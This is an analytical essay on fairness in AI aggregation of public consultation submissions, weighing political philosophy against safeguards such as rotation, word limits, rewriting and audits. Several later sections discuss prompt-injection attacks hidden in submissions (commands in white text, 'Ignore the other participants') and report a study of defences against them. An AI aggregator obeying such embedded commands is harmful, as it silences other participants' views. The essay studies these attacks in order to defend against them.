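A position effect violates this condition. Suppose that the first person in the list opposes fines for not voting and the fourth supports them. If they swapped submissions, the group would hold the same opinions as before. If the swap makes the statement more likely to support fines, the result depends on who was listed where.

The anonymity condition still permits many kinds of influence through form. Swapping submissions between people doesn't change the length of any text, so an aggregator that weighted submissions by word count would meet the condition. So would one that ignored every text in African American English, even though it would harm largely the same people each time.

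Voting theorists rarely face this problem, because a cross on a ballot paper has no style. With written submissions, someone first has to decide what counts as the ballot. If it is the whole text, length and rhetoric can have any amount of influence without violating anonymity. If it is only the substance, texts with the same substance should be interchangeable, and any effect of form violates anonymity. Choosing the second definition requires a reason other than anonymity.

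### What people could reasonably accept

Contractualists, who hold that principles get their authority from what people could reasonably accept, can object to influence through form. Whether somebody could accept a fine for not voting depends on what the fine would do to them, what others would gain from it and what the alternatives are. None of this changes when a submitter replaces a clumsy sentence with an elegant one. If the elegant sentence changes the group's principle, the principle depends on something that has no bearing on its authority. The argument is most relevant to consensus statements and to principles for AI systems, which are presented as acceptable to everyone. It is less relevant to summaries that only report what people wrote.

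In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the veil removes all knowledge of their personal characteristics and of their ideas about what makes a life good. Rawls concluded that they could not bargain in the usual sense, because nobody would know which advantages they had. A rich person, for example, could not hold out for low taxes. By the same reasoning, a gifted writer could not hold out for an aggregator that rewards good writing, and someone who might turn out to be barely literate would have a strong reason to refuse one.

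But Rawls designed the veil for choosing a society's basic principles, and he set a less demanding standard for everyday politics. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he wanted citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated to have roughly equal chances of influencing policy, whatever their social class. An aggregator that favoured people who could pay for a better chatbot would fail this standard, though it might allow one that favoured people with a natural gift for phrasing.

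In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it conflicts with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Applying this test means comparing individuals' complaints against a principle with other people's complaints against the alternatives. One such principle might allow organisers to use an aggregator that gives extra weight to polished writing. Somebody writing in a second language could complain that their reasons counted for less because of something unrelated to those reasons and hard to change. A polished writer's only complaint against a neutral aggregator would be that it took away a bonus. The first complaint is much stronger, so the second-language writer could reasonably reject the principle.

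However, Scanlon's test doesn't always favour ignoring form. If aggregators had to disregard everything except bare propositions, people who could explain a burden only by describing a particular week of their lives would have a serious complaint too. The test counts the reasons people in a given situation would have, whether or not anyone states them, but a real aggregator has only what submitters wrote. The process therefore needs clear accounts of burdens as evidence, and their clarity depends partly on form.

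### The case against calm argument

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders attacked the idea of a neutral way of arguing. Deliberative democrats want citizens to make decisions by exchanging reasons. Sanders objected that this usually means rational, restrained talk about a shared problem, which educated people are better at. In a passage quoted by the political theorist Peter Levine, she argues that people who already talk this way seem to be acting democratically, while impassioned or self-interested speech is implicitly excluded. She drew on studies of American juries, in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less and rarely became foreman. She didn't think better arguments would solve the problem, because prejudice seldom takes the form of a bad argument that someone could refute. Her alternative was testimony, in which people describe their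 own experience without first having to fit it to a common problem.

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which people take part but their words carry less weight because of unstated expectations about proper speech. A consultation with an open web form could have little external exclusion but a lot of internal exclusion. LSE's *Why its bad for democracy when we ignore the voices* (2019) calls the fair hearing that such people lack "uptake".

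Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, finds three arguments for rhetoric in Young's work:

- Dispassionate speech is often itself a rhetorical device, which makes a self-interested claim look neutral.
- Attempts to define a neutral way of speaking tend to exclude people with less power, because they are the ones whose speech fails the definition.
- Rhetoric can improve a discussion, since speakers who want to persuade a particular audience have to think about that audience's needs and interests.

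Chambers considers the third argument the most influential. It justifies rhetoric as useful to everyone, whereas the second justifies it only as a matter of fairness to the speaker.

Levine takes Sanders's concerns seriously, and found in research with Rose Marie Nierras that many activists from the Global South shared them. But he points out that privileged people often feel no need to give reasons. Autocrats say "because I said so", and their opponents demand an explanation. If he is right, an organiser can reasonably ask submitters for reasons, as long as the organiser doesn't treat a calm tone as a sign that the reasons are good.

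Treating all styles even-handedly might not be enough to make aggregation fair. *Democratic Equality beyond Deliberation* argues that the mass media shape the shared ideas people use when they deliberate, and that these ideas favour advantaged groups. If so, an aggregator might identify a familiar complaint from a few words but miss an unfamiliar one explained over several paragraphs.

The political theorist John Dryzek once insisted that rational argument must remain central to deliberation. In *Rhetoric in Democracy* (2010), he instead asked what rhetoric does for the deliberative system, meaning all the places where citizens and officials argue and decide. He thought rhetoric that reaches people with different commitments ("bridging") is usually preferable to rhetoric that unites people who already agree ("bonding"), but that this rule sometimes misleads. His test is whether rhetoric promotes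 an effective system that links "competent and reflective actors".

Dryzek applied the test to Pauline Hanson, an Australian politician who was willing to use racial stereotypes, and concluded that she had made the country's politics more deliberative overall, because views that had been marginal or taken for granted became explicit enough for others to engage with. Gormley, in *Deliberation, unjust exclusion, and the rhetorical turn*, objects that the people she targeted bore the harm and had no obvious reason to accept it. Scanlon could make the same objection, since his test doesn't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

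### First place in the list

Young's defence of rhetoric doesn't apply to a submission's position in the list, because position expresses nothing. If submissions are listed in order of arrival, the contractualist case against letting position affect influence is also simple, because people who heard about the consultation late could reasonably object to having less influence for that reason.

A random order is easier to defend. If every submission has the same chance of each position, the process is anonymous before the draw, even though one person gains from it afterwards. People accept lotteries when something can't be divided. But an organiser can usually run an aggregator in several orders, so a participant who lost out in a single draw could still ask why the organiser didn't do that.

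A lottery that is fair to people may be less fair to views. Suppose the model overlooks one submission in five, independently and at random. A reason that only one person gives will be missing 20% of the time, while a reason that five people give will be missing only 0.03% of the time. Everyone has the same chance of being overlooked, but almost all the risk of losing a reason falls on people whose reasons nobody else gave.

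### A long text with more reasons

Extra reasons are part of a submission's substance, not its form. If a principle's authority depends on the reasons for and against it, a twelfth good reason should count even if the same person gave the other eleven. The contractualist can therefore accept that the person who wrote 600 words supplied more of the reasons in the statement, but not that this person's opposition to fines counts as that of several people.

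Sanders and Young give more reason for suspicion. Writing twelve reasons takes time, education and confidence that somebody will read them. A cleaner who works two jobs may have just as many reasons but send only two of them. Tessler and colleagues note that well-resourced groups, with more time and knowledge of the process, can dominate traditional consultations. Here the critics of formal argument are objecting to a form of expression, although their objection is really to the conditions in which people write. An aggregator can't recover the cleaner's missing reasons by discarding somebody else's, so the organiser would have to ask her another question or find a better way to reach people like her.

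Padding is much easier to judge. It adds no reasons, and it takes up attention that other submissions could have had. A contractualist would give it no weight. Young might defend a digression that helped others understand the writer, but not a paragraph lengthened because long paragraphs have more influence.

### A moving personal story

Scanlon's test needs stories like the one about the neighbour who skipped meals to pay a fine, because the strength of a complaint depends on how heavy the burden is. The story doesn't show how many people would skip meals, though, so it doesn't justify saying in the statement that this is common.

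It is harder to decide how to weigh two people's reports of the same facts when one tells them better. On the contractualist argument, the two versions should have equal weight. Young's reply is that the better version may help listeners understand the facts more fully. Dryzek attributed Martin Luther King's success in reaching white Americans partly to his rhetoric, but that success also depended on people being able to hear him.

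In aggregation, however, the first reader is usually a language model. Young valued rhetoric, and even a simple greeting, because people acknowledge one another through them. If the other participants never see the story, it can't help them understand the neighbour, and it only affects how the model divides the space in the statement. Young's argument is much stronger if the statement quotes the story or if participants can read each other's texts. The same passage could therefore deserve more influence when people read it than when only the model does.

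A bare credential has a weaker claim to influence than a story does. Gormley's account of persuasion comes from Aristotle, who thought speakers should earn trust through how they argue, not through their existing reputation. By this standard, saying "I have advised on elections for twenty years" should earn a speaker little trust, while explaining how polling stations handle careless ballots could earn a lot.

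### A hidden command

Anonymity doesn't rule out embedded instructions, because an aggregator that obeyed any command, whoever sent it, would treat all submitters alike in the formal sense. The objection must instead be that a command to leave out everyone else's views gives nobody a reason to accept the result, and that each of the other participants could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it.

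The defence of rhetoric doesn't justify writing such a command. Gormley separates persuasion from manipulation partly by whether the audience knows what the speaker is doing. Persuaded people take the speaker's words as grounds for their own judgment. Manipulation often depends on concealment, as a command in white text on a white page clearly does. Gormley accepts that no principle separates all manipulation from all honest rhetoric, because much depends on the speaker's intentions. He leaves difficult cases to the people deliberating.

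His account raises the practical question of whether a sentence would still work if every participant could read it and knew what it was for. Unlike "Ignore the other participants", "The statement must mention the poor" could still work, because it is an open demand that the others can disagree with.

Dryzek judges rhetoric by its results, so his test leaves a little room to defend hidden commands. Somebody might claim that one exposed an organiser who was secretly using AI, as Elliott claimed about his court filings in Connecticut. But a model obeying the command is not acting as a reflective participant, and a harmless request would also have exposed the organiser.

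### Shared ground

The two sides agree more than the word "rhetoric" suggests. On Chambers's reading, Young asks people to resist judging an argument's quality by how it is expressed, and the contractualist wants the same. Both would condemn an aggregator that gave a reason less weight because it was expressed in dialect, in hesitant sentences or in anger. They would also agree that an organiser can't prevent this simply by telling a model to prefer calm, well-structured arguments, although that instruction may look neutral.

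Part of the remaining dispute comes from how people picture deliberation. Hammond (2025) writes in *Deliberative Democracy Without Deliberation* that supporters and critics alike often take the theory to require a practice modelled on Habermas's "ideal speech situation", an idealised discussion among equals. Critics who say deliberation excludes people are objecting to this reading. An organiser who wants to learn everyone's reasons doesn't have to make them all speak as if they were in a seminar.

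Both sides think that no reason should lose weight because of how someone expressed it. They disagree about whether a reason may gain weight from being expressed well, which Young's arguments allow. One person's eloquence needn't disadvantage others much in a conversation, but in a 200-word statement, an extra sentence for the best storyteller leaves less space for the other participants, who may have told their stories badly. This is a good reason to be stricter about eloquence when aggregating submissions than in a town meeting.

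### Strength of feeling

Suppose three of five members rate statement A at 5 out of 7 and statement B at 4, while the other two rate A at 1 and B at 6. A would win a vote by three to two. But B has the higher total rating, 24 against 17, and nobody rates it below 4, so B should win if strength of feeling counts.

Designers of aggregators have tried both approaches. Tessler and colleagues write that Bakker's team built the system that preceded the Habermas Machine and tested rules ranging from one that weighted everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. The Habermas Machine uses rankings, which record that someone prefers B to A but not by how much. Tessler and colleagues defend rankings by arguing that comparing the strength of different people's preferences is questionable and may reward those who overstate theirs.

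Scanlon gave a different reason for caution in a 1975 essay. Someone might be willing to go without decent food to build a monument to his god, but this doesn't give him as strong a claim to other people's help with the monument as he would have to their help in getting enough to eat. On this view, the strength of a claim depends on how important the interest is, and how strongly someone feels is only a rough sign of that. A participant who calmly mentions that a fine would take her food money has a stronger complaint than one who is furious about queuing at a polling station.

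Still, Sanders and Young would be right to warn against ignoring feeling altogether. Anger is often the first evidence that a policy harms people the majority doesn't notice, and someone who hasn't suffered the harm may not know which questions to ask. An aggregator could treat anger as a reason to look for the burden behind it, then give weight to that burden. It shouldn't measure feeling by tone, because people differ in how they express it. Someone who writes "I do have some reservations" may be as upset as someone who writes "this is an outrage". An organiser who wants to count intensity could ask everyone the same question about how much the issue matters to them, which would at least not depend on prose style.

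### One neutral style for everyone

An organiser could have a model rewrite every submission in the same plain style before aggregation. Contractualists have reason to favour this, because people writing in a second language would then compete with more polished writers on their reasons alone.

Young would reply that no style is neutral. Some participants already write in plain standard English, so rewriting would barely change their texts, but it would completely replace the wording of people to whom that style is unfamiliar. Gormley describes a related worry of the philosopher James Tully, that people outside the dominant way of deliberating must either stay on the margins or gradually take on the identity of those inside it. Automatic rewriting removes some of this pressure by letting people write as they like, but it also treats their own words as not good enough for the process.

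Some styles can't be removed without changing the substance. When Frederick Douglass campaigned against slavery in the United States, he rejected advice to argue more and denounce less, and answered with irony and ridicule. Part of his message was that his audience already knew slavery was wrong and deserved to be accused rather than given more proof. A summary like "The speaker opposes slavery and gives reasons" would omit that accusation. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) lists the loss of emotional and narrative content among critics' concerns about AI mediation and argues that participants must be able to contest how a system represents them.

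Whether rewriting wrongs anybody therefore depends on what the organiser does with the result. If the rewritten text is only a working copy, and submitters can compare it with their own and correct it, most have little to complain about. Eloquent writers lose an advantage, but they had no right to it. If the rewrite replaces the original in the public record, or goes to the aggregator without the submitter seeing it, the organiser is presenting the model's words as the submitter's. The wrong is greatest for people whose style is farthest from the model's, because their texts change the most.

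Tessler and colleagues suggest coaching as another way to offset differences in verbal ability. Before people submit anything, a model would ask clarifying questions to help them express their own views better. Submitters would still choose their own words, but Tessler and colleagues warn that a model that builds rapport with someone could also manipulate them. A coach that kept suggesting calmer wording would also reintroduce, before aggregation, the preference for calm argument that Sanders and Young criticised.

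## Which safeguards reduce the effect, and what do they cost?

An organiser has to match each safeguard to a problem. Shuffling submissions does nothing about padding, for example, and a word limit doesn't stop a command hidden in a submission. Some safeguards also remove content or introduce errors of their own.

### Shuffling and rotation

Shuffling submissions at random takes almost no effort or computing time. It breaks up blocks of similar submissions and stops people from gaining a good position by sending theirs early or late. But it doesn't make the model treat all positions alike. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested shuffling on questions that came with conflicting pieces of evidence. It estimated each piece's contribution to the model's answer with a method based on Shapley values, which average the difference a piece makes when added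 to various combinations of the others. After shuffling, the first piece still contributed most. When the evidence reflected different perspectives, its share was about 47% for both Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, compared with 6 to 7% for the sixth piece. The task was answering questions, not combining opinions, but the result suggests that shuffling mainly changes whose submission gets the advantage.

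Rotation shares the advantage of position among the submissions. With five submissions, the organiser runs the model on the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD, so that each submission is in each position once. However, most neighbours stay the same. B comes directly after A in four of the five orders, and C never does. If A is a furious attack on fines and B is a mild defence of them, the model reads the defence straight after the attack in all but one run.

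Ten orders are enough to balance the positions of five submissions: ABECD, BCADE, CDBEA, DECAB, EADBC and the same five reversed. Each submission then appears in each position twice, directly follows each of the others twice, and comes before each of them in half of the orders. Covering every possible order would take 120 runs.

Rotating 1,000 submissions one place at a time would take 1,000 runs. Shuffling them, dividing the list into ten blocks and rotating the blocks takes only ten, and puts every submission in each tenth of the list once. Even this may be unnecessary, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent effect of order with 500 or 1,000 comments. Rotation is better justified in small groups, because Ma found an advantage for the first of three articles.

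### Five texts that cannot be averaged

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can run a model on several orders of the options and average its predictions. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a study of models that process audio, reports that this consistently reduces position bias in language models. Averaging works there because each run produces a probability for every option, but running a model on five rotations of a group's submissions produces five statements, which can't be averaged.

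Picking one of the five texts at random is no better than shuffling once. Asking a model to merge them gives it another ordered list, so position could affect the result again, although it should matter less because the five texts are similar.

The organiser could instead keep only the reasons that appear in at least three of the five statements. Suppose a reason has a 90% chance of appearing when its author is first and a 40% chance in any other position, and that the runs are independent. After five rotations, each person's reason has a 49% chance of being kept. This treats everyone equally, but the chance falls from 90% for the person who would have been first and rises only from 40% for the others. Keeping every reason that appears at least once would raise everyone's chance to 99% but make the statement longer. In either case, somebody has to decide when two differently worded sentences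 give the same reason.

### Word limits and points per person

A word limit is easy to explain and enforce. In the example with nine people who write 50 words and one who writes 600, a limit of 100 words would reduce the tenth person's share of the words from 57% to 18%. It wouldn't necessarily remove many reasons, because a submitter who knows the limit can fit four reasons into 16 words. But submitters would have less room to explain their reasons, and people who can describe a burden only by telling a story need more words than people who can name it.

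Extracting points from each submission separately lets people write as much as they like. This is better than a length limit when the organiser wants to collect every concern, but it replaces a visible limit with a model's judgment about what counts as a point. Limiting the number of points per person would stop a long submission from gaining an advantage when the model splits one complaint into several, but the submitter should choose which points to keep.

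An organiser can also ration the space in the output. Boehmer and colleagues set a total budget of B words for n people. Their procedure admits a statement of c words only if at least

c × n / B

people support it, and then sets aside that many supporters so that they can't pay for a further statement. With ten people and 200 words, each person has 20 words to spend, and a 60-word statement needs three supporters. The length of their submissions doesn't enter the calculation.

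Length could still affect the result, because GPT-4o reads the submissions when it drafts statements and predicts who will support them. The proportional guarantee weakens as these predictions become less accurate. The method also needs a prediction of each remaining person's support for each candidate statement. Because it produces several statements, it suits an organiser who wants to report the range of opinion, but not a group that has to agree on one text.

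### Neutral rewriting

If rewriting every submission in a plain style works, the terse and formal versions of the compulsory-voting paragraph should both become something like "Against. Fines hit the poor hardest. People forced to vote may choose carelessly." The rewrite should also drop the claim to twenty years' experience if the organiser can't check it.

Other losses are harder to defend. A rewrite might turn "I'm not sure, but I think fines would hurt people like my neighbour" into "Fines would hurt the poor", which removes the writer's doubt and the mention of a neighbour. Gudiño-Rosero warns that structured summaries of this kind can lose nuance, invent reasons or change how an opinion comes across. Style might also affect the rewriting model, for example if it extracts more reasons from fluent prose, which would move the form effect to an earlier step instead of removing it.

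An organiser could reduce the losses by recording each submission in separate fields for the submitter's stance, certainty, reasons and any personal experience, keeping the personal experience in the submitter's own words. But keeping more of the original wording also passes more of the submission's style to the aggregator.

The choice of rewriting model matters too. Gudiño-Rosero suggests picking a model at random from a large pool for each submission, mainly so that attackers can't prepare for a particular one. This could also keep one model's biases from affecting every submission, provided the models have different biases.

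Systems that predict people's votes need a different safeguard, because rewriting a submission won't help if the prediction is wrong. Tessler and colleagues suggest asking a participant a clarifying question when the reward model is unsure, and having the voting rule account for that uncertainty. They also report that the Habermas Machine's small, dated reward model predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model, because DeepMind had trained it on people's actual rankings. Buying a newer model may therefore help inarticulate participants less than collecting rankings from more people like them.

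### Three defences against embedded instructions

The only substantial test of defences in aggregation is Gudiño-Rosero's, which used Llama 3.1 8B. He added three defences one after another.

1. A detector, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, read every text and replaced any that seemed to contain an embedded instruction with the words "Opinion Deleted".
2. Each remaining opinion became a structured summary, with a stance assigned by a small classifier and a list of reasons written by GPT-4.1 Nano.
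3. Further training rewarded Llama for listing each participant's stance, working out the majority and only then writing the statement. The training used 239 questions, and the tests used the other 62.

The table shows the misalignment rate for these defences and for some alternatives.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured summaries | 41.6% |
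| Detector, structured summaries and training to tally stances | 20.2% |
| A calculator tool in place of the training | 29.6% |
| Other methods of training a model to resist injected text | 46–47% |

The detector removed 99.3% of the injected texts and no genuine opinions, but the misalignment rate fell by only about ten points. Each attacked prompt contained one injected text, so after detection only about 0.7% of the prompts still had one. Even if every remaining attack succeeded, they would explain only 0.7 of the 47.7 points that remained, so the other 47 must have a different cause.

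The model may write a different statement by chance, react to the words "Opinion Deleted", or fail to work out what the majority thinks. Gudiño-Rosero's recalculated majorities already account for the deleted participant.

The results for the full set of defences also suggest that most of the remaining changes were ordinary errors. When the attacks opposed a policy, 21.1% of the originally unclear statements moved to supporting it, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Between 27% and 29% of the statements that had opposed a policy became unclear, whichever side the attack favoured.

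A perfect detector could have lowered the rate by at most another 0.7 points. Almost no commands were left by then, so nearly all of the later fall from 47.7% to 20.2% came from structured summaries and training making Llama better at reporting a majority, rather than at resisting commands. Many of the changes without any defence were probably ordinary errors too. The detector's ten-point gain roughly indicates how much the attacks contributed, though their true contribution could be larger if deleting opinions caused new errors.

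Better reporting of majorities is still valuable, but an organiser may not need a specially trained model to get it. Ordinary software can count the stances, and the organiser can reject any statement whose stance doesn't match the count. Training a model to follow the majority also replaces the task of finding common ground, and a model could score perfectly on Gudiño-Rosero's measure by siding with the larger group every time.

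### The cost when nobody attacks

With all three defences in place and no attack, about 15% of outputs took a different stance from the undefended model's. Some of these changes may be due to chance, and some could be improvements, because the undefended model's statements often failed to match the majority. But many of them can't have been improvements. If the comparison covered all clean prompts, of which the undefended model got 63% wrong, changing 15% would still leave at least 48% wrong. If it covered only the prompts where the undefended model had matched the majority, every change was a new error.

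Most consultations will contain few attacks, so this cost matters. Let q be the share of groups that contain one. The full set of defences changes fewer outputs than having no defence only if

20.2q + 15(1 − q) < 57.9q,

which requires q to be above about 28%. The calculation is rough, because all three figures include chance variation and because a change that an attacker chose is worse than a random one. It still suggests that the full set is a poor bargain for a parish council whose residents are unlikely to attack the model.

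Detection alone affects genuine submissions much less. The detector flagged no genuine opinions, so a group without an attack would have gone to the model unaltered. It might flag some in a real consultation, where sincere opinions can read like commands. Deleting a flagged text also deletes any real reasons it contains. Zaghouani proposes holding such texts back for review, with a log and a right of appeal. If the detector flags five submissions out of 1,000, a member of staff can read all five in a few minutes.

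The 99.3% figure also comes from one set of readable attacks that weren't written to evade this detector. Gudiño-Rosero argues that any published detector becomes a target, because attackers can study it and write attacks that evade it. An organiser should therefore expect a detector to catch careless attackers and should limit the damage that more careful ones can do.

### Why an earlier version reported rates near zero

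The January 2026 version of the study reported much better results for a similar set of defences. Attacks on the fully defended model succeeded 0 to 1.9% of the time, and the defences changed only 1.2 to 3.7% of outputs when there was no attack. The success rates were low mainly because Gudiño and colleagues left out every unclear statement and counted only switches between "for" and "against".

Suppose 100 statements oppose a policy when there is no attack. With an attack and the defences, 70 still oppose it, 28 are unclear and 2 support it, so 30% have changed. If the researcher drops the unclear statements, only 2 of the remaining 72, or 2.8%, have changed.

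Gudiño and colleagues left out unclear outcomes because a small disturbance can easily tip a statement that is already undecided. They wrote that including these outcomes gave much higher rates. But moving a group from a clear view to an unclear one is a serious failure, and it is what the orders to declare agreement impossible are meant to achieve. The narrower measure doesn't count these shifts, so the October figures are the better guide for an organiser.

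### Merging in stages

Gudiño-Rosero and Tessler and colleagues both suggest merging texts in stages to limit any one text's influence. With the town's 1,000 residents divided among 100 virtual tables of ten, an attacker whose command takes over one table's statement controls one statement in 100. If all statements have equal weight at each later stage, the attacker has 1% of the influence. This is ten times a resident's fair share of 0.1%, but far less than a command could achieve if all the submissions were in a single prompt.

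The protection is weaker against a group. If ten attackers are seated at random, they will occupy between nine and ten different tables on average. One per cent of the residents could then capture nearly 10% of the table statements. Random seating at least stops them from choosing the tables where they would do the most damage. The organiser must also check that no table's statement repeats the command.

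The method adds little reading for the model. If submissions average 65 words and statements 126, as in DeepMind's experiments, the model reads about 79,000 words instead of 65,000. Rotation is also practical, since ten runs are enough to put each member of a table in every position.

The main drawback is that each stage leaves things out, particularly the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables. An organiser can reduce this by having each table send on, with its statement, a count of stances and a list of the reasons its statement omits, for instance "nine in favour, one against; the one opponent fears fines for carers". Software could add up the counts, so a view held by one person at each of 100 ten-person tables would show up as 10% of the town.

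A resident can compare one table's statement with the ten paragraphs it summarizes to see whether it relies on views that no one expressed. That check is hard to do on a summary of 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues mention research in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, so a second model could point reviewers to doubtful sentences. Nobody seems to have measured whether errors accumulate from stage to stage.

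### Letting participants rank the statements

Participants can reject a bad statement if they have others to choose from. This also solves the problem of the five rotated texts, because the group can rank them and a voting rule can pick one. This step uses people's real rankings instead of predicted ones, so a person who writes poorly has the same vote as anybody else.

Ranking protects well against a command in a submission that works only sometimes. If the command takes over half of the drafts at random, it will take over all four on a ballot about 6% of the time. If it works on every run, participants have no better draft to choose, so they need a way to reject all four or to write critiques. Small biases may survive ranking in the same way; for example, if every draft omits the same hesitant person's reason, ranking can't restore it.

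Reading four 126-word statements takes a few minutes, but all 32 candidates that the Habermas Machine might generate would come to more than 4,000 words. In a large consultation, many people won't come back to vote, and those who do may have more time or stronger views than the rest. Voters can also be strategic, and Tessler and colleagues warn that repeat users of such a system may learn to manipulate its results.

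Gudiño-Rosero suggests grouping similar opinions and having participants choose among summaries of each group before the model looks for a consensus. Participants could then reject a summary that contained a command or left out most of their group's opinions.

### Letting people check how the system represented them

The simplest check is to show each submitter the record the model made from their text. A record such as "Against; burden on the poor; careless votes" takes seconds to read, and the submitter is the best person to say whether it is right. Similarly, Tessler and colleagues propose a display that lets participants see and correct predicted votes while they deliberate.

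The final statement is harder to check because it is difficult to trace a person's influence on it. Zaghouani's framework, which nobody has yet tested, would link each clause to the submissions behind it. It would compare their meanings, and it would also remove a submission, generate the text again and see whether the clause changes. If 300 people say that fines hurt the poor, removing one of them will change nothing, but all 300 can still find their reason in the text. A low score on the removal test therefore doesn't mean that the system ignored somebody.

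Participants could then challenge a clause. In Zaghouani's example, 12 of 200 people in a debate on transport want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design" but omits their main point, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. When one of them objects, the system offers three new wordings and the objector picks one.

Each participant would get three challenges per round, with a bonus for people whose views are rare. The bonus is small, since the formula gives 4.9 challenges to someone in a group of 6% and 3.8 to someone in a group of 60%. Zaghouani's estimate of four hours of staff review for 5,000 participants seems optimistic. If one in ten submitted a single challenge, staff would have 29 seconds for each.

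A right to object also favours people who have time and are comfortable complaining. Hesitant writers whose reasons were left out of the summary may be the least likely to object, so a lack of objections doesn't show that people approve. An organiser can compensate by contacting people directly. The scoring model from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* takes about 0.03 seconds to estimate how well a summary represents an opinion, so it could score 1,000 opinions in half a minute. Its scores agree only moderately with human ratings, so it is unsuitable for declaring a summary fair. But it could list the 50 people whom the summary seems to represent worst, and staff could ask them, along with 50 people picked at random, whether they object.

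Tracing clauses to people reduces their privacy. In a small town, "likely influenced by submission 47" may be enough to identify the author. Submitters could see their own links while the public sees only totals.

### An audit that an organiser could run and publish

Whether any of these safeguards is worth its drawbacks depends on the model, the prompt and the kind of submissions, so an organiser should measure the effects of position, length, style and commands in its own system. The following audit would do this.

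1. Before submissions open, record the exact model, prompt, settings, length limits and rule for ordering the texts. Publish a cryptographic fingerprint of this record, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the record later. This commits the organiser without giving submitters a prompt to practise on.
2. Decide what to measure and how large an effect would be unacceptable. One possible rule is that no change of form may move the output more than a tenth as far as reversing the submission's stance does.
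3. Choose about 20 test submissions, some with common views and some with rare ones, from both evenly divided and lopsided groups. Get the writers' permission, or write realistic substitutes.
4. Prepare eight versions of each input. In three, the plain submission is at the beginning, in the middle and at the end. In the next four it stays in the middle but is padded, is polished, has an unsupported credential or contains a harmless command, such as the request for a flower's name. In the last, its stance is reversed. People who don't know the purpose should check that the padded and polished versions keep the original reasons.
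5. Run every version many times, including the plain one. Record the output's stance, which reasons appear and how strongly it states them.
6. Repeat the runs with each safeguard switched on, and count how often it changes the output when there is nothing to defend against.
7. Ask the test submissions' writers and other participants to rate a random sample of the outputs without knowing which version produced them.

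With 100 runs of each version, steps 4 and 5 take 16,000 runs. The model would read about 1.4 billion tokens with all 1,000 submissions in a single prompt, but about a hundredth of that with tables of ten. A staged design therefore takes much less computation to audit, although the later stages need their own tests. An organiser who can't run the full version could test fewer submissions, but should then report that the test would have detected only large effects.

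In a small audit, paying participants is likely to cost more than computing. For a proposed experiment with 750 participants, Zaghouani estimates $9,000 to $11,250 for participant payments and $200 to $400 for model use. He also wants independent auditors to have access to the logs, which would be a useful check on an organiser with an incentive to report favourable results.

The published results should include every effect the audit measured, whether or not it passed, with its margin of error. They should also list the safeguards that the organiser tried and rejected, the number of real submissions that the detector held back, and the outcome of any appeals. A table showing that padding works could encourage people to pad their submissions, so the organiser can wait until submissions close to publish the full results. If it plans to use the same detector again, it can give the detector's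 details only to the auditors.
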